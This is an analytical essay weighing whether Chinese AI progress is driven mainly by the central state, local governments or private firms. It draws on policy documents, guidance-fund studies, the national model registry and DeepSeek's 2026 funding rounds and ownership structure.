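# Is Chinese AI development driven mainly by the state or by private companies?

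## The two readings and who holds them

China is one of the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and since July 2017 its government has aimed publicly to lead the world in the field by 2030. Analysts disagree about who drives its progress. In the state-driven reading, the Communist Party and the central government direct Chinese AI, and firms carry out their strategy. In the firm-driven reading, private companies lead, while central and local governments encourage, fund and constrain them. Few people hold a pure version of either view, but much policy, particularly in Washington, relies heavily on one of them.

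The party leadership means Xi Jinping, the general secretary, and the Politburo, a body of some two dozen senior officials. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 ("the 2017 plan"). The ministries under it that matter most for AI are Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and leads on rules for AI services. The mainland's 31 provincial-level governments, and the cities under them, have their own budgets and ambitions. State-owned companies run the phone networks and the largest banks. The big private companies are Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), Tencent (messaging and games) and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok).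 There are also thousands of start-ups, of which DeepSeek is the best known abroad.

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "driven by", which covers at least five questions:

1. *Who sets the goals?* A national target is evidence of direction only if firms would have aimed somewhere else without it.
2. *Who pays?* The money can come from founders, private investors, central funds, or a city government that wants to outdo the city next door.
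3. *Who owns and runs the labs?* A state fund can hold shares in a lab and leave every technical decision to the founder.
4. *Who supplies the chips?* Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and data centres, and foreign companies make many of the best chips.
5. *Who can forbid or compel?* A government that can shut a lab tomorrow may have had no part in founding it.

The answers need not agree. The word "state" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the central government or government at any level. When a provincial government spends heavily on AI against Beijing's wishes, that is evidence of state involvement but also evidence against central command. Several of the texts below shift between these meanings.

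### The case for central direction

People who hold the strongest version of the state-driven reading argue that the Communist Party sets the goal, keeps to it for a decade, and has enough influence over companies that their pursuit of profit ends up serving the plan. They don't claim that officials design models. On their view, fierce competition between companies is compatible with state direction, because a government can get what it wants by making companies compete.

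US national security bodies have pressed this view hardest. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. Its final report, published in March 2021, accused China of a "centrally-directed systematic plan to extract AI knowledge from abroad" through espionage, recruitment, technology transfer and investment (quoted in NTD's *US Urged to Boost AI Weapons to Counter China's Rise*). The report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* called for a stronger government role in American technology but rejected "a state-directed economy" and "a five-year plan", which suggests the commissioners thought China had both. However, the accusation covers only the acquisition of foreign knowledge, which China could plan centrally without planning its AI industry.

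*China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a monograph by Richard Uber for the National Intelligence University, gives a fuller picture. It uses information up to the end of 2020 and presents the author's own views. Uber found that a vice premier oversees the AI plans and that party guidance "permeates through academia and private industry". Scientific associations with close party ties help carry national strategy into firms and universities. The monograph's best evidence comes from the pandemic, when, Uber argues, the central government quickly pulled the industry together for one purpose. Health-code apps covered the country in under 30 days. This shows that Beijing can mobilise firms in an emergency for a task with a clear end, but not whether it can do so for years on research problems where nobody knows the answer.

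By 2026 Congress was using stronger language. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", from chipmaking machines up to applications. Its members traced this goal from the Made in China 2025 industrial policy of 2015, through the 2017 plan, to the five-year plan that began in 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairmen wrote, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." They called the free release of these models a deliberate national strategy and argued that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute sustain the leading labs through heavy losses.

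If they are right about the losses, the state plays a large role in funding Chinese AI and some role in owning it. But the company documents that the committees gathered came from American users of the models, including Airbnb and DoorDash, so the new evidence is more about adoption in the United States than decisions in Beijing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), wrote of "China's open AI model strategy", a phrase that assumes, perhaps correctly, that the releases of several rival labs were one national choice.

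Matthew Johnson (2025) gives the closest reading of Chinese documents on this side in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Johnson traces China's pursuit of it to the 2017 plan, in which the State Council listed mathematical theory for "general" AI among the research targets. In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI and called on scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. The city of Beijing and two central ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Inner Mongolia held AGI competitions. In April 2025 Shanghai started an AGI programme, and Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive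 opportunity and win the advantage". That August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that China has tied research and deployment into "a single, state-directed project".

The documents do show continuity, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2017 plan is so broad that almost any later policy could be traced back to it. Cities and provinces were also writing AGI into their policies years before the State Council issued AI+. Johnson treats them as testbeds for central objectives, but the centre may instead have adopted what the localities had begun, and the dates alone can't settle which reading is right. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the House Select Committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who in Chan's view want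 to put AI to use. Both analysts assume that policymakers have a goal and that it matters. Still, if two specialists in Chinese policy disagree about what the goal is, it may be too unclear to guide the people running AI labs.

### The case for firms, and for cities

Later sceptics of central direction rely heavily on Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that drew on Ding's own translations of Chinese policy texts. Ding disputed four "myths": that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that China's approach is top-down and monolithic, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety. Only the first two bear on who drives Chinese AI. Against the third, Ding built an index of national AI potential on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, though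 those scores are now out of date.

The best-known example of AI planning that predates the State Council's plan is Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, which announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan was published. Companies had also begun planning for AI. But much of Ding's other evidence consists of earlier documents from the central government itself. A 2016 State Council plan put AI sixth among 69 tasks for government, four central agencies issued a three-year AI plan around the same time, and in February 2017 AI joined the official list of science megaprojects. These documents refute the myth as Ding states it, but they don't show that the central government followed cities and companies, because they only move the start of central planning back by a year or two.

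The evidence against seeing China's AI effort as a monolith is stronger. The three-year plan had given four agencies a mandate to advance the AI industry. The 2017 plan put an implementation office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and did not mention the other three. When the office opened, 15 agencies took part, and the industry ministry published its own action plan. Ding also points to the importance of private firms. In October 2017 Alibaba announced $15 billion of AI-related research spending, three times the size of Tianjin's fund. But Ding grants that the central government "plays an important guiding role", and gives an example that is hard to classify because influence ran both ways, in which the industry ministry called in 30 leading companies to help work out its AI indicators.

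Triolo and Scott went further in 2019 in *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*. They concluded that companies lead and government then supports them, because SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Malong, then leading specialist AI companies, all dated from 2014 or earlier. They also argued that the best firms would keep growing without that support. But the founding dates don't show who sustained these companies afterwards, and Triolo and Scott themselves mention that the government buys security applications from some of them.

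The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) that the national strategy for AI is closer to "a loose slogan" than to a worked-out policy. In Zeng's account, local governments have been mainly responsible for growth in their own areas since the market reforms of the late 1970s, and the central government steers them with slogans it keeps vague so that everyone can find something in them. By the end of 2016, 14 provinces had already issued 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after July 2017, and Zeng argues that many of these were old plans with a new label, which let provinces claim central support for what they were already doing.

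The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces published their own targets for the same year, which add up to 344 billion yuan. That is more than twice the national target, so the provinces were not simply dividing it among themselves. Companies also labelled ordinary products as AI to collect subsidies.

Zeng's evidence is strong against the idea that Chinese AI development follows a chain of command. It is weaker for the further claim that private enterprise drives Chinese AI, since the examples of market-made innovation are bike-sharing and digital payments. The state also plays a large part in the industry through provincial governments, 14 of which subsidised AI before the central government asked them to, even if they don't reliably follow its orders.

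The popular version of the firm-driven reading is Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee had run Google's business in China and by then ran a venture fund, so he knew the people he was writing about and had a financial stake in their success. He argues that years of copying, price wars and dirty tricks made Chinese internet entrepreneurs hungrier and faster than their rivals in Silicon Valley. He names four things a country needs for success in AI: plentiful data, tenacious entrepreneurs, capable AI scientists and a friendly policy environment. He discusses government mainly under the last of these. Lee thinks the 2017 plan mattered because ambitious local officials learned from it what to back, and responded with subsidies, purchases and infrastructure that sped up adoption. He accepts that this wastes money but thinks the speed is worth it. He differs here from Triolo and Scott,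 who think the best companies would have managed without the state. Lee's account implies that those companies would have progressed more slowly without it.

### How Chinese leaders describe it

Official statements support both readings, sometimes in a single document. The party's constitution has stated since October 2017 that the party leads everything. Xi has said of AI that core technologies must be "firmly in our own hands", in a passage quoted by Zeng. Officials call their approach to achieving this the "new whole-nation system", in which the state mobilises ministries, elite laboratories and companies together for a strategic aim. According to Johnson, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

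The same leaders give enterprises the leading role in innovation. The readout of the April 2025 Politburo session calls for a "collaborative innovation system led by enterprises", a phrase that Johnson, who argues that the state directs AI development, quotes in an endnote. According to Uber, the national science programme for 2006–2020 already aimed at "enterprises becoming main players in technological innovation".

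None of this settles much. The party claims to lead everything, so its claim to lead AI doesn't show that it controls AI any more than it controls textiles. Officials have been calling for enterprises to lead for nearly twenty years, and they might be describing the system or admitting that it doesn't yet work that way. In Chinese official usage, "enterprises" also includes state-owned ones, so enterprises could lead without private firms doing so. Everyone below the leadership also has reasons to repeat its words. Zeng calls the provinces' enthusiasm for central AI slogans a political performance, and the same suspicion should extend to company executives whose speeches match the latest directive. Leaders' statements are decent evidence of what they want, but budgets, share registers and decisions are needed to show who acts on it.

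### Western views from 2017 to 2026

In the first years after the 2017 plan, many Western writers took it as a description of how the system worked. Zeng collected examples. Ives and Holzmann wrote in 2018 of a top-down approach that "mobilizes massive amounts of capital and labor towards a specific target", and a 2019 report for Congress found that most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as an advantage over the United States. By then China specialists were disputing this view, with Ding's report as their main reference. In 2021 the NSCAI commissioners made central direction an official finding, at about the time Beijing's crackdown on its large internet companies made those companies harder to see as independent. In early 2025 DeepSeek, a private start-up, released a model that rivalled American ones. Johnson wrote that autumn that the party had seen AGI as within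 reach since the release.

Congressional reports in 2026 emphasized the state's role, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack". In June, David Lin argued in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that Washington had based its response on a mistake and that market forces drive China's AI rise "as much" as state direction does. Lin describes fierce competition within the industry. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and its rivals followed within days. Labs poach each other's researchers, and provinces fund competing companies. Anhui's AI plan cites regional competition as the reason for its investments. Lin does not dispute that Beijing has the legal means to compel firms.

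Both camps cite the low prices of Chinese AI as evidence. Lin attributes them to too many companies competing in one market. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks state-backed labs are trying to create dependence by charging prices that American developers struggle to match. The prices alone fit either explanation, so choosing between them depends on who covers the losses and whether they would keep doing so without a political reason.

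*China's Approach to AI* (Haiqing Yu, September 2026) applies each reading to a different layer of the industry. Yu uses an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The stage is energy, data centres, chips, talent and platforms. Since 2022, for instance, a national project has moved computing work to inland provinces where land and power are cheap. Firms then compete on top of this, within limits that the state sets, in what Yu calls "managed pluralism". This account fits more of the evidence than either reading alone, though the slogan somewhat overstates the government's role. By Yu's own account, Alibaba and Huawei make AI chips, and Huawei sells everything from the chips to the cloud service and the software that developers write for them, so companies are also building a good part of the stage.

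## From the national plan to local spending

The 2017 plan reaches most companies through local governments. The central government sets goals, and local officials, who want credit for meeting them, spend on subsidies, purchases and investment funds. Companies respond to the money. Officials and companies have some freedom at every step, and the state-led and company-led readings of Chinese AI development differ mainly over how much.

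### What the State Council asked for

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists, is an English version of the plan. The State Council set three deadlines, each with a target for the AI industry and a larger one for related industries.

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
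| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

These are totals for whole industries, with no quota for any company. Ministries can't reach them just by giving orders, because the size of an industry depends on what customers buy.

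Under "Market-Dominant", one of the plan's basic principles, the State Council let companies choose their technical approach and gave them the main role in setting standards for commercial products. Government was to handle planning, policy support, security, market regulation and ethical rules. But in the preceding principle, the State Council praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", a phrase Chinese officials use for big state projects. For funding, it wanted public finance to guide and the market to dominate. It listed several channels, including research programmes and start-up funds, but set no budget.

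### Blueprint or wish list

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) that the plan works as a signal. The plan's strategic objectives take up 530 words in English, compared with 6,704 for its tasks, which include maritime robots, swarm intelligence and smart fisheries. Sheehan describes the tasks as the central government's "wish list", with rewards for local officials who deliver some of them.

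The word counts don't prove this, since a blueprint would also have a long list of tasks. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, provides better support. He found that the plan gave "little insight into how these should be achieved" beyond spending money. Sheehan also compares AI with high-speed rail, which central officials designed and state-owned companies mostly built. The government spent about $360 billion in a decade on 13,670 miles of track. It couldn't do the same for AI because most of the people who knew how to build the technology worked for private companies.

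Local officials responded quickly. A police bureau in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each firm that moved in 5 million yuan for research. Sheehan thinks these officials wanted promotion, and that the State Council's backing had made AI a good way to stand out. The exact criteria for promotion are secret, so his explanation of their motives is an inference, but it fits what scholars know of the system. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), by the law scholars Cheng and Lim, draws on earlier research to argue that officials rise partly by producing measurable results, such as economic growth and better technology.

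It is harder to tell how much of this spending the plan caused. Zeng showed that fourteen provinces had AI plans before the national plan existed. Looking back on the plan in 2025, Sheehan granted in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that officials sometimes use such policies to claim credit for what was happening anyway. But Sheehan had talked to entrepreneurs and investors at the time, and still believed the plan had sped up the field.

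Sometimes the central government responds to what a province has already started. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a cool climate and cheap hydropower, began developing cloud computing in 2011. According to Cheng and Lim, it became the country's first official big-data pilot zone in 2014, and in 2021 the central government included it in its programme for moving computing work inland. An analyst who looked only at events from 2021 onward would miss the earlier local work and see a province carrying out a national plan.

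Sheehan noted two exceptions to the wish list. The central government took a much more top-down approach to military projects and to AI chips, for which it set specifications and provided abundant funding. In 2018 Sheehan expected local efforts to be much larger than both. He also expected waste, probably tens of billions of dollars. He thought local spending, such as a mayor's purchase of cameras with AI software, was better suited to spreading proven technology than to producing breakthroughs.

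### The national team

Sheehan's other top-down exception was the "national team", the companies the Ministry of Science and Technology named to run "open innovation platforms". On these platforms, smaller firms can use a leading company's data, software and computing resources. The ministry chose four companies in November 2017: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018, and by August 2019 there were 15 platforms.

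DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes the terms of joining the team. A company applied by choosing a branch of AI, and experts working for the ministry judged its technical ability and the likely results. Members had to do research, help develop their branch of the industry, share data and open-source software, help small firms get started, and report to the government every year. In return, they got an official endorsement and access to resources the state controls. Baidu got places to test its cars, Tencent got public medical data, iFlytek got to work with the courts, and SenseTime got access to surveillance systems.

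Sheehan thought the title reflected "existing realities" more than it spurred anyone to act. DigiChina largely agrees, since leading AI companies in other countries were building similar platforms and the Chinese ones would probably have appeared without central planning. That seems right about the platforms, but no private investor could have given iFlytek access to Shanghai's courts, which worked with the company on a system for handling cases. But Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what firms may do with government data, and that many firms rely on public, synthetic or their own data instead.

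Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, offers a theory of why the team grew. Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that keeps improving, has uses across many industries, and brings benefits only when those industries change how they work. AI developers can't make all these changes themselves, because they lack the data and skills of hospitals, banks and factories. On this argument, governments do best by helping knowledge move between AI firms and everyone else. Backing two or three champions or setting self-sufficiency targets doesn't do that, because both policies restrict who can use whose work.

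The national team fits the theory fairly well. The ministry let in more firms, opened applications to smaller ones, and didn't reserve any branch for one company. For example, it gave JD.com, an online retailer, the platform for smart supply chains, but Alibaba kept competing in that field. Ding names one exception, CloudWalk, a facial recognition company that got much of its money from government funds, though CloudWalk isn't on Cheng and Lim's list of the team's 15 members.

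Ding also describes developers ignoring officials' push for self-sufficiency. The industry ministry promoted Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub, but most Chinese developers preferred GitHub. In a 2021 survey of Chinese computer-vision specialists, over 70 percent of those working in the field used PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, while 6.5 percent used a Chinese one.

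However, this is a theory about which policies suit AI, and governments often adopt policies that don't suit their purpose. Ding warned that opposing trends might prevail. Some have since strengthened because American limits on chip exports have made self-reliance more urgent for Beijing. The paper is better evidence about how the ministry handled software firms before 2022 than about Chinese AI policy now.

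### How guidance funds work

The Nanjing zone's fund is a guidance fund, a tool that local governments have come to rely on. Central and local governments set up these funds to steer public and private money into industries they favour. A guidance fund is usually a partnership in which investors supply the money and a managing partner decides where to put it. The fund buys shares in companies, or puts money into other funds that do. According to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China’s $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020), the shares seldom bring control, and the money tends to go to industries such as chipmaking, where risk and low short-term returns put off private investors.

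Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, note that many of the outside investors, whom officials call "social capital", are state-owned companies and banks, so much of the outside money isn't private. Researchers disagree about who picks the companies. Beraja and colleagues describe a government agency as the managing partner, with a veto over investments, while Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, say that governments leave the choice to professional managers. Practice probably varies, which matters because these funds are much stronger evidence for the firm-driven reading if professionals do the choosing.

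Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) counted 1,741 government guidance funds by early 2020 in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET. Officials had set a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, about $1.55 trillion, but the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan. Quoting the target as money spent therefore overstates spending more than twofold. Even the money raised covers every favoured industry, not only AI.

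Beraja and colleagues traced investments from 1,863 government funds through as many as four layers of other funds and found that $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This count is generous because they identified AI firms by keywords in official registrations, including "big data" and "automation". Much of the money probably went to firms that have never built an AI model. AI firms received 23 percent of what the government funds invested, compared with 21 percent for private funds, so there is little sign in the totals that officials used these funds to push AI harder than the market would.

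Private funds' AI investments are concentrated in the rich coastal provinces, while those of government funds are spread much more evenly and have an outsized presence in poor provinces. Private funds also chose stronger firms, which had produced about three times as much software as the government-backed firms by the time of the investment. Software output at the government-backed firms then grew by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than at the privately backed ones. This is partly because a firm that starts with less can grow faster in percentage terms, and the privately backed firms still ended up with more software in total. But the growth counts against the suspicion that officials mostly fund hopeless firms.

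Among AI firms that received both government and private investment, the government invested first in about 71 percent of cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when public money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues suspect that investors treat an official's choice of a firm as a hint about future policy. The pattern in this part of the market looks closer to the reverse of Triolo and Scott's view that companies lead and government then supports them. Beraja and colleagues do not settle whether the results justify the cost, and they warn that giving officials so much discretion may tempt them into corruption.

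Cheng and colleagues help explain why cities adopted these funds. In 2014 China's legislature tightened the rules on local borrowing, and the State Council barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they looked for other ways to support industry. Cities that had subsidised firms most heavily moved furthest into venture capital, though the effect was small: an extra percentage point of subsidy before the reform led to 0.4 percent more government venture investment after it. In those cities fewer new firms appeared, but the new ones had more capital, and patents rose. Central policy also favoured the funds, but part of the boom seems to have been a side effect of the borrowing rules.

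### State money without state control

Since then the state's share of investment has risen. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reported that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the money committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The figures come from a Chinese data provider, Zerone, and cover only the deals it tracks. They include all industries and count money promised to funds, so they don't measure how much of China's AI start-ups the state owns.

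The share also rose partly because other investors left. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to data Sheehan collected. Many investors were wary after the government's treatment of technology companies between 2018 and 2023. The state's presence is smaller when measured by direct investment in companies. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that only about one in three Chinese start-ups took money directly from a state investor between 2019 and 2023. It also reports that state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai have become the leading investors in AI.

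Cheng and Lim's ownership figures look very different. They found that the state's average stake in the 15 national-team companies was 6.17 percent at the end of 2024, and that it had no stake in ten of them. The largest stake was 41.6 percent, in the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. The paper is inconsistent about which of these companies the state controls, so the table of shareholdings is a better guide than the text. Because the table covers only parent companies, it leaves out the small stakes that a fund under the CAC has bought in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

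Cheng and Lim's explanation is that the state prefers influence to control. A subsidiary of China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, held about 12 percent of iFlytek in 2021 and had promised not to buy more without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. But it could nominate a member of the committee that advises iFlytek's board on strategy, large investments and research priorities. Cheng and Lim think this makes a company attentive to policy while its founders keep running it. Founders may not welcome the arrangement, however. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, in which firms often resisted state-linked investors because such investors tend to interfere with management.

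The two sets of numbers are compatible. Chen's figures cover new funding for mostly unlisted companies, while most of Cheng and Lim's 15 companies grew large before the state became the main investor. A start-up founded today is far more likely to need public money than Tencent was, so the view that companies drive Chinese AI development fits the older companies better than the newer ones.

### Rewards, vouchers and tighter budgets

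Local governments also still give companies grants. Since 2023, companies have had to file AI services in an official model registry before opening them to the Chinese public. The central government built the registry to control content, but many local governments now cite the number of registered models as a measure of success. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for a registered model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan for foundation models, the large models that other products run on, and dozens of other cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing.

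A reward of five million yuan is about $715,000, more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. MiniMax's figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but a reward of this size could still affect where a small company settles and whether it registers a model. Qian warns that some registered models may exist mainly to collect the money. Five provincial-level areas, including Beijing and Shanghai, account for over 80 percent of the models and are among those that can afford the largest rewards.

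Cities also hand out compute vouchers, which pay part of the cost of renting time in data centres. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, and Zhejiang province offers up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. These amounts are enough to train a small specialised model but far too little for a large general one. Cities also issue model vouchers, which help firms buy access to existing models, provided the models are on the registry. Central planners encouraged compute vouchers, but local governments issue them and set their value.

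The State Council used the same method in the "AI+" policy of August 2025, whose priority sectors include science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Sheehan describes such policies as "call-and-response," in which the leadership announces a priority, and officials and companies earn rewards for doing almost anything that advances it. One target is for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese policy specialists, whether this target covered the whole economy or only the priority sectors, and got different answers. Without a way to measure progress, nobody can enforce the target, so it serves mostly to show how much the leadership cares about AI adoption.

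Sheehan doubts that the response will be as strong this time. Local governments have lost much of their income from selling land, and government revenue has fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investors are also warier. But the cities that matter most for AI are among the richest, and official approval may let local officials try cheap experiments without fear of punishment. Sheehan still leans towards pessimism, and expects that if AI does spread quickly through the economy, the policy won't be the main reason.

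Banks and stock markets may supply some of the missing money. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on the five-year plan that began that year, Paul Triolo notes that large Chinese banks were increasing their lending to technology firms, with some planning increases of about 30 percent, and that AI companies were raising money on stock markets. Since the state owns the largest banks, funding could come to depend more on institutions that answer to the central government and less on mayors.

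The central government has also begun to restrain the competition it encouraged. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant at Trivium China, explains in the same DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to build data centres, partly to meet national targets and often without checking whether they had the electricity or the customers. In the new plan the central government calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer reads as taking back authority over where data centres go. The same plan may give companies more freedom. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, points out that it offers leading firms "greater autonomy" over technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. When they wrote in March 2026, there was little evidence of either change in practice. The State Council had tried to stop cities competing through subsidies in 2014,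 but Xuhui still offered 5 million yuan per model a decade later.

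## Who owns the labs and who pays for the chips

Local rewards and guidance funds show who spends money around AI. The model registry is a better guide to who builds the models, because each filing names a developer. Qian reviewed more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found that private companies had dominated both building and launching models since 2023. State bodies had become more active but remained far behind.

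Among state-owned companies, China Telecom had five models in the registry and China Mobile had three. State-backed institutions also tend to build different kinds of models from private companies. Some, such as Shanghai AI Lab, build general-purpose models, but more build specialised ones. Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi made a model for legal cooperation with South-East Asia. Public hospitals and state-controlled banks mostly registered chatbots that answer questions. Qian thinks these institutions are filling gaps that private companies ignore.

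However, the filings are a poor measure of who does the most important work. Qian combined a list of models with a longer list of algorithms that generate text, images or sound, so 6,000 filings don't mean 6,000 models. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), only 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025. A bank's chatbot counts as much as a leading model. Developers rarely file updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry. The registry also leaves out military systems, internal company tools and services sold only abroad. Qian's study is good evidence about AI products for the public, but it can't rule out a large state effort elsewhere.

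Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found state ties in about 22 percent of the 3,739 entries in an earlier version of the registry, from April 2025. Trivium defined state ties broadly, including any company in which a state fund held shares alongside private owners. DeepSeek would meet that definition today, although its founder still controls it.

### DeepSeek before and after outside money

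Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and paid for it with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he already owned. When its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, the company had never raised money from outside investors, which made it a strong example for the view that private companies drive Chinese AI. Officials also hadn't expected generative models like DeepSeek's. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time of the 2017 plan thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition, and had not yet seen the potential of generative models.

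People who think the state mainly drives Chinese AI could also cite DeepSeek. Chinese universities, most of them public, had trained nearly all of its researchers, and party leaders treated its success as a national one. But neither fact shows that officials directed its work before 2025.

DeepSeek became harder to classify in 2026, when Liang took outside money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang was the largest investor in the first round, although people had expected the national chip fund to lead it. The round closed in June and raised roughly 51 billion yuan, of which Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, put in just under 1 billion.

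State-linked investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, compared with 2 percent in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, CITIC Securities and CICC. The Information reported these details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised them in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

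| Round | Money raised | State-linked share | State-linked money |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 51 billion yuan | 2% | about 1 billion yuan |
| October 2026 | 105.5 billion yuan | 27% | about 28.5 billion yuan |
| Both | 156.5 billion yuan | 19% | about 29.5 billion yuan |

The combined share is much closer to the October figure because the October round was twice as large. State-linked investors supplied nearly 22 percent of the outside money, which excludes Liang's own 20 billion yuan. The June figure may be slightly low, because the newspaper 证券时报 reported in *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) that several large state-owned banks had also acquired indirect stakes through a national green development fund.

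### Why a fifth of the money is not a fifth of the control

An investor's share of the money raised is different from its share of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put DeepSeek's value after the October round at about 615.5 billion yuan. At that valuation, even 105.5 billion yuan would buy only about 17 percent of the company.

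Nearly all the October money went into a partnership that holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. Based on the contributions listed in 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), the two phone companies, the two investment banks, funds tied to China Life, and a fund tied to the state-backed chipmaker SMIC together hold about 26.5 percent of the partnership, or 4.6 percent of DeepSeek. The National AI Industry Investment Fund holds another 0.39 percent of DeepSeek directly, according to the share register published in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). State-linked investors therefore own about 5 percent of the company, plus whatever they hold through other funds. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang holds about 67 percent, directly and indirectly.

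The gap in voting power is even wider. In June, every outside investor except the National AI Industry Investment Fund put money into a partnership that Liang manages, and gave up any vote. They also agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed earlier. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reported that investors in the October partnership also have no votes, and that Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages it. The National AI Industry Investment Fund again bought its shares directly. If these shares carry the same rights as those it bought in June, the central government has a vote that Tencent lacks, but that vote is far too small to decide anything.

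Liang also seems to have had most of the bargaining power. According to 杨, investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and DeepSeek told them little about itself. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

State-owned phone companies can still offer DeepSeek data centres and customers, and CITIC Securities is helping it prepare for a Shanghai stock exchange listing, which needs official approval. Cheng and Lim's idea that the state prefers influence to control could fit DeepSeek well. But Asia Society analysts call DeepSeek "partially state-owned" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which could easily lead readers to imagine a stake much larger than 5 percent.

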